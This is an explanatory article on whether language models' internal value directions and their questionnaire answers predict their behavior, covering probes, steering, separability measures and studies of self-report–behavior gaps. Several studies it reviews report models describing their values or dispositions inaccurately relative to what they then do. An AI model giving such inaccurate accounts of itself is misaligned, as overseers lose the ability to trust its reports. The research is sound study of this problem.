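# Internal value representations as predictors of language model behavior

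## What would it mean for a model's internal values to predict its behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to favor some things over others, such as honesty over deception, and anyone who uses a model has reason to ask which of those values will affect its behavior. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. Since about 2023, researchers have also recorded the numbers that the network computes as it runs, searched them for patterns that correspond to values, and tried to change the model's output by changing those patterns. This is called representation engineering. It is an empirical question whether its measurements predict a model's choices better than the model's own answers do.

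Suppose a used-car dealer wants a language model to answer customers' messages. The dealer first gives the model a questionnaire, on which it rates the importance of honesty as 6 out of 7. Later, a customer writes about a hatchback. The model's instructions include the car's service record, which lists a failing gearbox. While the model processes the conversation, a researcher records its internal activations and computes a single honesty score from them. The model then writes its reply, which either mentions the gearbox or leaves it out.

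The 6 is a stated value, which is what a model says it values when asked. The reply is enacted behavior, which is what the model does in a task when nobody is asking about its values. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that people who give questionnaires to models treat the answers as predictions, which assumes that one disposition underlies both the answers and the actions. Using the internal score to predict the reply assumes that whatever the researcher measured also influences the model as it writes the reply.

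People often treat three claims about such a score as one: that researchers can read honesty from the numbers at all, that what they read influences the reply, and that it predicts the reply better than the 6 did. But some of these can be true while others are false. A model that has learned from novels and court transcripts needs some internal marker for lying to follow the plot, whether or not its own replies are honest. A score can also predict the reply without reflecting anything that influences it, as a barometer predicts rain without causing it.

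### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model first turns each token of the conversation into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller open models, and each layer adds something to it that depends on the tokens so far. The vector that comes out of a layer is the activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

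A value direction is a vector of the same length as an activation, and researchers usually get one by subtraction. They collect texts that express honesty and texts that do not, run the model on both sets, average the activations of each set at some layer, and take the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{honest}} - \bar h_{\text{dishonest}}$$

Kocielnik and colleagues call this difference of means the de facto standard. They take the activations at the last token of the prompt. The internal score is the projection of a new activation $h$ onto the direction $v$, $s = h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$.

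Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the honest texts averaged (4, 5) while the dishonest ones averaged (1, 1). Subtracting the dishonest average from the honest one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The honest average scores 6.4 along this direction, and the dishonest average scores 1.4. If the hatchback conversation produces the activation (2, 3), its score is 3.6, slightly on the dishonest side of the 3.9 midpoint.

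A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that does a similar job by learning from labeled activations which weights best predict the label. In an example from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers to get the log-odds that the next words will be in French. A probe that predicts its labels accurately shows that the activations contain the information, but the model itself may not use it.

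Researchers test whether a direction influences the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha\, v / \lVert v \rVert$. With $\alpha = 2$, the hatchback activation moves from (2, 3) to (3.2, 4.6) and its score rises to 5.6. If the model then mentions the gearbox more often, the direction has some causal influence on the reply. But a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output, so the important comparison is with random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions per model and counted an effect only when it differed from theirs by a wide margin.

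### Why a direction might stand for a concept

It isn't obvious that something like honesty should correspond to a direction. The assumption that it does is the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version. Each concept $C_i$ that is present has its own vector $c_i$, and the activation is their sum:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

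For the hatchback conversation, the sum might include vectors for cars, customer service, the gearbox and honesty. This would explain why subtraction works. When a researcher subtracts the average over many dishonest texts from the average over many honest ones, the vectors for cars and customer service cancel because they appear equally in both, leaving the honesty vector minus the dishonesty vector. But this works only if the two sets don't differ in anything else on average. If the honest texts are also longer or more formal, the "honesty" direction will include length and formality too.

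Older evidence for the idea comes from word vectors, where subtracting "women" from "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) adds a theoretical argument, based on a small mathematical model of text in which hidden concepts generate the next token. It shows that the training objective (predict the next token) and the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, together push concepts toward linear form. Experiments on LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in a model's first phase of training. It also describes work from 2023 that uses one geometry to define both the direction used for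 probing and the direction used for steering.

It is less clear how far this carries over to values. "King" and "queen" are single tokens that differ in one respect, but no pair of words differs only in honesty. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) identifies reliance on single-token pairs as a limitation of earlier methods because it ignores the wider context. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. If a representation counts as the same after the space is stretched along one axis, for example, then the angle between an honesty direction and a fairness direction has no fixed meaning.

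### Attitude strength in people

The idea that some internal values might matter more than others comes from social psychology, where an attitude is a person's general evaluation of something. Psychologists once assumed that attitudes guide action. In the late 1960s, Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence and suggested that people's reported attitudes had little relation to what they then did. Later studies found sizable relations under some conditions, and Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, sums up the answer to whether attitudes and behavior are related as "a resounding 'sometimes'". Average correlations range from −.20 to .73, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists therefore began to ask when attitudes predict behavior.

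Psychologists' main answer is that an attitude predicts behavior better when it is strong. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty (1995) defined a strong attitude as one that persists, resists change, and affects how a person processes information, makes judgments and acts. Two people may both rate honesty 6 out of 7, but if only one of them holds the attitude strongly, her rating should be more useful for predicting how she would sell a car with a bad gearbox.

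In Fazio's account, an attitude is a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it, and the link can be strong, weak or missing. If the link is strong, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as the person encounters the object, without her trying to recall it, and affects how she sees the situation. If it is weak, she has to form an opinion on the spot from whatever is salient. Psychologists call the ease of retrieval "accessibility" and measure it by how fast a person answers a question about the attitude. They can increase it by having people express the attitude repeatedly.

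Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. They included only studies in which experimenters created attitudes toward unfamiliar objects, because past experience with a familiar object may have produced both the attitude and the behavior. Attitudes correlated more strongly with later behavior when they were easy to recall and stable over time. Direct experience with the object and frequent reporting of the attitude made it easier to recall. Confidence in the attitude, one-sided information and information relevant to the behavior strengthened the correlation by making attitudes more stable.

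If a strong attitude is defined as one that affects behavior, then "strong attitudes guide behavior" is true whatever people do. Fazio makes the same complaint about older definitions of attitude, which presupposed consistent action and so assumed the answer to the question. The claim has content only if researchers measure strength by something else, such as response time, and then check it against behavior. Likewise, the claim that a language model's internal values predict its behavior has content only if researchers measure those values separately from the behavior.

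### Indirect and direct measures

Psychologists have also tried to measure attitudes without relying on self-report, which is roughly what reading activations does for models. Their best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person sorts faces and words using two keys. In one round, young faces share a key with good words and elderly faces share the other with bad words. In another round, the pairing switches. If the person sorts faster with the first pairing, researchers infer that she associates good more strongly with youth than with old age.

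Does measuring people's internal attitudes predict their behavior better than asking them? *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman et al., 2009) pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation with behavior of .274 for the IAT and .361 for self-report. Self-report predicted behavior less well on socially sensitive topics, and the IAT was the better predictor of behavior between Black and white people. Each measure also predicted some behavior that the other did not.

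Frederick Oswald and colleagues disputed this in 2013. Their pooled estimate for the Black–white studies was .148, against .236 in the earlier analysis, and they concluded that the IAT is of little use in predicting who will discriminate. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, attributed most of the gap to which correlations were counted. Oswald's group had included many for which no theory predicted a relation, among them correlations with behavior toward white people only, which averaged about zero. Oswald's group replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the IAT remains a poor predictor of discrimination however the data are analyzed.

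The larger analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik et al., 2018), covered 217 reports and 36,071 people. Indirect and direct measures each made a small independent contribution to predicting behavior, with weights of .14 and .11. Study design mattered far more. The IAT correlated with behavior at .37 on average in studies that used the standard test, a closely matching behavior and a few other favorable design choices, but at .02 in studies that lacked those features. So in people, measures that bypassed self-report did not generally predict behavior better than self-report did, and how closely the measure matched the behavior made a large difference. This is a reason not to assume that a score taken from a model's internals must predict behavior better than a questionnaire just because it is internal.

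### Two hypotheses

Transferred to language models, these two lines of research suggest different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The direct-prediction hypothesis is that the internal score itself predicts the action. To test it, a researcher runs the dealer's model on, say, 200 conversations about defective cars, records the honesty score $s_i$ in each, and checks whether the defect comes up more often where the score is high:

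$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{disclose}_i) = a + b\,s_i, \qquad b > 0$$

Such a result can look better than it is for two reasons. First, the last layer's activation determines the next token's probabilities, so a probe applied there just before the word that matters reads off the answer rather than predicting it. A fair test uses an activation from well before the reply, or a direction found on other material. Second, the comparison with stated values can be unfair. The model's 6 is the same in all 200 conversations, so it can't be used to predict which ones end in disclosure. A fairer comparison would use the model's answer to a question about the particular car in each conversation.

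The strength hypothesis is that internal strength shows when the stated value will predict the action. Here the internal measure doesn't forecast anything by itself; it says how far to trust the questionnaire. One model and one value give a single data point, so the test needs many values, or many models. For each value $j$, let $V_j$ be the model's rating, $S_j$ some internal measure of strength, and $B_j$ how often the model acts on the value:

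$$B_j = a + b\,V_j + c\,S_j + d\,V_j S_j, \qquad d > 0$$

The last term carries the claim. A positive $d$ means that ratings track behavior more closely where the internal measure is high.

Either hypothesis could hold alone. The honesty score might barely vary across the 200 conversations, and so predict nothing about them, while the values with high $S$ are still the ones whose ratings match the model's conduct. Or the score might sort the conversations well while $S$ has no bearing on which ratings match conduct. The two hypotheses can also be combined. *On the Relationship between the Indirectly Measured Attitude Towards Beer* asks whether an indirect measure of people's attitudes to alcohol predicts their drinking better when the attitude is more accessible, and notes that almost no one had studied this question for indirect measures.

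### Where the analogy is loose

Attitude strength varies across people and across attitudes, and psychologists can gauge it by timing each answer. A standard language model runs every token through the same number of layers, so it has no obvious counterpart to a quick or hesitant answer. Researchers instead use measures such as separability, which is how little the internal scores of examples that express a value overlap with the scores of examples that do not.

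Separability depends on both the model and the dataset. Blunt sentences for and against lying will probably separate cleanly in almost any model, if only because the words differ, while sales replies that differ in one omitted fact may hardly separate at all. The same value in the same model would then look strong on one dataset and weak on the other. A person's response time also depends somewhat on how a psychologist phrases the question, but the psychologist doesn't construct the person's attitude from the questions, whereas researchers construct the representation of a model's value from the dataset.

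Steering experiments show that this dependence can be large. Kocielnik and colleagues built steering directions from models' own choices in two gambling-like tasks, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon before it bursts. Each direction strongly changed how much risk the models took in the task it came from, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that either direction represented the models' general attitude to risk.

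Durability is also hard to apply to models. A model's weights stay fixed between conversations, so its values persist over time by default, but they might vary in how well they hold up against a prompt that pushes the other way. The closest equivalent to impact is steerability, which is how much the output changes per unit of steering. But steerability is already a measure of behavior, so finding that more steerable values have more effect on what a model does would be close to the circular reasoning that Fazio warned about.

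## How well do a model's own statements predict what it does?

Published estimates of how well models' statements predict their behavior range from about zero to roughly the correlation psychologists find between people's statements and behavior, partly because the studies measure different things. A used-car dealer, for example, might want to know which of several models is the most honest (a correlation across models), whether a given model will put honesty ahead of making a sale (across values), or in which conversations it will mention a defect (across conversations). A questionnaire could predict one of these well and the others badly.

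### Personality traits

The Big Five, psychologists' most widely used personality scheme, covers five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models one questionnaire on the Big Five and another on self-control, then ran the models through text versions of psychological experiments. In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. In a test of sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion), the model answers a moral dilemma, reads that the user disagrees, and answers again. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the model's confidence in its factual answers was accurate and stable.

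About 24% of the links between a model's self-rated traits and its behavior on tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone should make about 5% significant, so the self-ratings probably had some relation to behavior. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50%. Someone who reads that a model rates itself as very agreeable therefore still can't tell whether to expect more sycophancy or less. Larger models did somewhat better, though only the largest Qwen model, whose links matched the human direction 82% of the time, was clearly above chance.

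Training models to follow instructions made their answers to Big Five personality questions 40% less variable, but a model could describe itself consistently and still behave differently. Telling a model to play an agreeable character sharply raised its self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on its sycophancy.

The problem may be that the Big Five describe people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times, and the answers fell into five stable groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 for the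 same five qualities.

Across the 25 models, self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The models did differ in ways that observers could see, since the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of three language models acting as judges. Noise in the human ratings capped the possible self-report correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, far above what Contreras found. Verbosity came closest to that limit, at 0.40, but with so few models even this is statistically compatible with zero. For guardedness, the trait observers agreed on most, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters rated it slightly more guarded than average.

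In his study, self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at 0.18 with ratings by humans. Many researchers use a language model to score behavior because it is cheap, but such a judge may share the biases in the self-ratings of the models it scores. Studies that rely on one could therefore make self-reports look more accurate than they are.

### Values

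Agreeableness and verbosity are not values, so a model's statements about its values might still predict its behavior better. Most researchers who test this start from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sorts what people care about into ten broad values, such as benevolence, security and power.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used two language models to write actions that express each of the ten values. This gave them 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that express different values. Ten models answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. The researchers compared each model's ten questionnaire scores with how often it chose the actions for each value. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who did the same two tasks with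 a sample of the scenarios.

With only ten values to compare, a correlation of 0.32 could easily arise by chance. Averaging over ten models doesn't help much, because their choices were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models. The best predictor of which values a model would act on in these scenarios was therefore another model's choices, and the model's own questionnaire answers added little. An internal score would have to be compared with the same baseline. Four of the models picked the action that expressed a named value 88.7% of the time when told to, so misunderstanding the options doesn't seem to explain the weak correlation.

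*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on Schwartz's list of 56 specific values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. In each setting, the models rated how far they agreed with each value and, separately, chose between an action that expresses it and one that goes against it. For health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it.

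Models' statements conflicted with their choices in 14% to 19% of cases. This low rate is weak evidence that statements predict choices, because 70% to 80% of all responses were on the "agree" side, so always guessing "agree" would also be right most of the time. The F1 score is a better guide because it measures how well the statements pick out the rarer "disagree" choices. It is 1 if they pick out every such choice with no false alarms, and falls with each miss or false alarm. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen, Clark and Mitra put random guessing at about 0.3. Most models' statements therefore helped predict their choices to some extent. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo, which rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it 1,385 times, and did the reverse only 36 times.

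*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, by an unrelated group (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), reports a similarly weak relation. The word "probing" in the title is misleading for readers of interpretability research, because here it means asking a model survey questions and reading its answers or the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. They call a set of these probabilities a "value representation". They didn't train anything on activations, so their results are not evidence about internal measures.

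One study used 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and everyday scenarios that GPT-4-turbo wrote for each question. In a scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. Open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the survey questions and rated how much they favored each action. The correlations between the answers and the ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models. Several of the smaller models showed no significant correlation, or a negative one.

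The models in this study rated the actions but never had to choose one, so the study compared two kinds of statement. Even these agreed poorly, perhaps partly because the survey answers were unstable. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the option labels often changed a model's answer, which would weaken any correlation. The correlations used answers averaged over such variations, which should have removed some of the noise.

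### Questions about the situation at hand

A model can act on a general value in many ways. A model that rates both honesty and kindness highly could reasonably tell one customer about the gearbox at once and break the news more gently to another. Asking the model about the case at hand leaves less room for such variation, and Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) did roughly this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. For each of several thousand requests for advice, a model marked whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, and a language-model judge recorded which values the advice supported.

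The match between the models' stated values and their advice was better than chance but far from close. On the 500 requests used to compare four models, F1 scores, averaged over the three possible labels, ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, against about 0.30 for random guessing. When the models reasoned step by step before writing, the match got worse for three of the four. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, for example, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because a value the advice doesn't mention counts as neutral. If a model marks six values as worth encouraging and then writes a short reply that touches on three of them, it gets three mismatches without acting against anything it endorsed.

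*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-reports with the advice they give. The researchers rewrote items from psychological questionnaires as rules for giving advice, such as that someone who is upset with another person should try to see that person's side. From these rules they built 2,262 scenarios in which one course of action follows the rule and another goes against it, and they asked 25 models to recommend one. The self-reports were poor predictors of the recommendations. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Random variation in the advice can't explain this mismatch, because when the researchers sampled a model's advice 20 times, over 90% of the samples on average favored the same action, even in scenarios that divided people evenly.

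*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in specific scenarios, across 23 topics. For example, a model was asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then had to fill in the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse. The two frequencies differed by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, roughly the gap for a model that endorses a principle nine times out of ten and follows it about half the time. But some of the general questions weren't about the model's values. One was about whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and in the matching scenario the model played a man choosing between two women. A model can believe that most people choose by looks and have its character choose otherwise without contradicting itself.

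In nearly all of these studies, the "behavior" is a recommendation or a choice in an imagined situation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises this problem for research on which tasks models prefer, since a model can claim a preference without facing the consequences. That study required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Few studies comparing stated values with actions have made models act on their choices.

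### Asking about the exact behavior

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior offers a better way to predict them. It holds that an action comes directly from the intention to do it, which depends on the person's attitude to the action, what she thinks others expect of her (the "subjective norm"), and whether she believes she can do it ("perceived behavioral control"). A questionnaire based on the theory specifies the action, its target, the context and the time. A researcher using one would ask the dealer's model whether it intends to mention known defects when a customer next asks about a car, rather than how much it values honesty. Intentions measured this way correlate with people's behavior at about 0.47.

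Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the gap in earlier work came from using the wrong questions. They are largely the same group that wrote *The Personality Illusion* and ran the steering experiments on risk-taking. They gave 11 models questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior and the Big Five questionnaire, then four tasks: the card game, the sycophancy test, a test of honesty and a text version of the Implicit Association Test. A Theory of Planned Behavior item for the card game might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

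The researchers ran each model under 54 settings to get variation within a single model. The settings differed in temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens), random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, built around opposite policies such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The researchers then correlated each model's answers with its behavior across settings and pooled the results over models.

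When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the model's answers correlated with its behavior at 0.40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks. The theory should apply to these tasks because they involve deliberate choices. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The honesty figure comes from questions about the model's attitude, and the other two from questions about its intentions. On the same tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behavior at only 0.06 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

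The task measures "honesty" narrowly, as whether a model's stated confidence in its factual answers matches their accuracy and how that confidence changes on review. Both the questionnaire and the "behavior" are therefore the model's reports about itself. A high correlation between them gives little reason to expect that the same questions would predict whether the model tells a customer about the gearbox.

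The correlation also varied widely between models. Averaged over tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the questionnaire predicted the first model's behavior well, while the second tended to do the opposite of what its answers predicted. The models' figure of 0.40 and the human figure of 0.47 are close, but they measure different things. The human figure compares different people, who don't usually have their questionnaire in front of them when they act. The model figure compares settings of the same model, which had just read the questions and its own answers.

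### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the temperature, seed and system prompt the same. Much of the agreement between the models' answers and their behavior disappeared. The first two columns of numbers below show how well the answers predicted behavior. The last two show how similar a model's answers, and its behavior, were between the two versions.

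| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The two designs separate two explanations of why a model's statements and actions might agree. One is a common cause, where something stable in the model, such as what it learned in training, shapes both. If training has made the dealer's model inclined to disclose defects, it may endorse disclosure in a questionnaire and also mention the gearbox to a customer in a separate conversation. The other is priming. When the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, the questionnaire becomes part of the task's input. A model that has just rated "I intend to mention known defects" at 7 out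 of 7 may then mention the gearbox because that statement is in its input. In a separate conversation, the model would not have seen the questionnaire.

For sycophancy, the evidence favors priming as the explanation. The models gave fairly similar answers in both versions of the experiment, but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other. The questionnaire seems to have changed how the models responded to disagreement, and without it their answers no longer correlated with their behavior. Asking a model about its intentions before testing it for sycophancy could therefore produce behavior that users never see. Gu and colleagues had noticed the same danger and put each prompt in a new conversation, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

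Most of the correlation for honesty remained, as we would expect from a common cause. Kocielnik and colleagues call this provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire weren't true opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. For the card game, both correlations are weak and the difference between them isn't significant.

The result for implicit bias is harder to interpret. Models that stated a stronger intention to categorize people without bias showed more stereotyped associations, whether or not the questionnaire was in the same conversation. A strong negative correlation is still useful for prediction if it is known beforehand. The researchers attribute the correlation to training that shapes what models say about bias more than it shapes their associations. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers correct the sign of the behavioral score according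 to which version of the questionnaire the model answered. If they reverse the sign for one version, a model that always shows the same bias and always endorses unbiased categorization over quick, intuitive categorization would produce a strong negative correlation even if its intentions did not affect its bias.

Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations: Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.65 and Llama 3.3 70B at 0.66. The correlation for Qwen3-235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The researchers also assigned the models 30 different characters, because changing the temperature and random seed might hardly change a model's dispositions, leaving little for a questionnaire to predict. The characters often made the models' self-descriptions more varied, and usually more stable between conversations, but didn't bring behavior into line with them. The correlation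 for sycophancy rose only to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell to 0.38.

### What an internal measure has to beat

The correlation with behavior that an internal measure must exceed depends on which questions a researcher compares it with. An internal score that correlated with behavior at 0.15 would beat a Big Five questionnaire, but that would be a reason to stop using the Big Five for this purpose, not to read activations. To beat questions about the specific behavior asked in the same conversation, the score would need a correlation above about 0.40, or above 0.67 on the honesty task. If the questions were asked in a separate conversation, it would need to exceed 0.53 for honesty but only a value near zero for sycophancy.

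Using separate conversations for the questionnaire and the internal score also tests the score more fairly. If a researcher records activations after a model has filled in a questionnaire, the activations carry traces of the questions and answers, and the score may predict behavior only because it reflects what the model has just written. To settle whether the model's answers or the internal score predicts behavior better, a study would ask a specific question in one conversation, take the internal score from another that doesn't contain the question, and test both against the same later behavior.

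## How is the strength of an internal value direction measured?

The honesty score of a conversation depends on which texts researchers use as examples of honesty, which token and layer they read, and how they turn the activations into a direction. Researchers also measure the direction's strength in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

### From examples to a score

Researchers start with a set of contrasting texts. For example, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) pairs a response that strongly expresses a value with one that doesn't. Ideally the two texts differ in nothing else, but this is hard to achieve. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o to write positive and negative examples of the value of security. Of the 25 most frequent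 content words in each group, 22 hardly appeared in the other. The security texts often used words like "digital" and "financial", so a direction built from them would partly represent the topic of online banking rather than the value of security.

Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o write an opposite version of each text, keeping the scene and sentence structure the same. The number of one-sided words fell from 22 to 8, and those that remained included "safe" and "freely", which express the value itself. They also checked which output tokens the new security direction favors. These included "diligence" and "awareness" but also "Installing" and "/security", so the direction may still partly reflect the computing sense of "security".

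Next, the researcher has to choose where in the text to read the activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation at the answer letter, such as A or B. They randomized which letter stood for the target behavior so that the direction wouldn't just represent the letter. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained their probe on the token that ends the user's message, before the model has written anything. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tracked values over whole conversations and read the last token after each reply. Other probes combine the activations from all the tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes some that pool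 them into one vector and others that learn how much weight to give each token. In the dealer example, only a token before the reply can help forecast whether the reply will mention the gearbox.

The measurement also depends on the layer. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on a validation set, data set aside for such choices, and chose layer 13 for one model and layer 21 for the other. The best layer for reading may not be the best for steering. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues' probe generalized best at layer 32, while steering had its largest effect at layer 23.

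The researcher then turns the activations into a direction. The difference of means, $v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$, uses only the average of each group. A trained probe also takes into account how the examples spread around those averages. Jin and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text expresses the value:

$$P(\text{value} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

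They use the weights, scaled to length 1, as the value direction: $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$. Another common method, linear discriminant analysis, takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations and corrects it for the spread within the groups: $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$. Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, averaged over the two groups.

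Projecting a new activation onto the direction gives its internal score, but the units are arbitrary, because activations are larger in some models and layers than in others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, rescales the score so that the average negative example gets −1 and the average positive example gets +1:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(h - m)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad m = \frac{\bar h_+ + \bar h_-}{2}$$

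The hatchback conversation, which scored 3.6 between averages of 1.4 and 6.4, gets −0.12 on this scale. Liscio and colleagues, who compare different values, instead subtract each value's average score over the training set and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. If the conversation then scores 1 for both honesty and kindness, each score is one standard deviation above that value's training-set average, but the model doesn't necessarily give the two values equal weight.

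### Separability: how cleanly the model encodes the value

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher computes honesty scores for new replies that people have already labeled honest or dishonest. The honest replies have a mean score of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the dishonest ones have a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Held-out accuracy is the share of new examples that the score classifies correctly, where "new" means that they played no part in finding the direction or the cutoff:

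$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct classifications}}{\text{number of held-out examples}}$$

If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the groups are the same size, a cutoff of 1.2 classifies about 84% of the replies correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends on the cutoff and on the mix of examples. If one label is much more common than the other, always guessing that label gives high accuracy.

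AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen honest reply scores higher than a randomly chosen dishonest one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the score is no better than chance, and 1 means that every honest reply scores above every dishonest one. The discriminability index $d'$ measures the distance between the two means in units of their typical standard deviation:

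$$d' = \frac{|\bar s_+ - \bar s_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}} = \frac{1.8 - 0.6}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(0.25 + 0.49)}} \approx 1.97$$

For normal distributions, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is about 0.92 here. The difference between the two measures matters most when the groups barely overlap. Moving the honest mean from 1.8 to 3.0 would double $d'$ to 3.95 but raise AUROC only to just under 1.

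Real value probes can do somewhat worse than this example. Liscio and colleagues trained probes for Schwartz's ten values on three datasets of labeled text. At the best layer of each of three models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.3 to 1.4 if the distributions are normal.

Separability also depends on how the researcher found the direction. In the earlier two-number example, the honest and dishonest averages differ by (3, 4). Suppose that within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. Along the difference of means, $d'$ is about 1.5. Linear discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (3, 0.25), which puts little weight on the noisier second number, and $d'$ rises to about 3.2. The model and the texts are the same in both cases, so researchers who report separability should state which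 method they used.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use measures that take in the whole activation rather than just its projection. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance of the two groups:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-}$$

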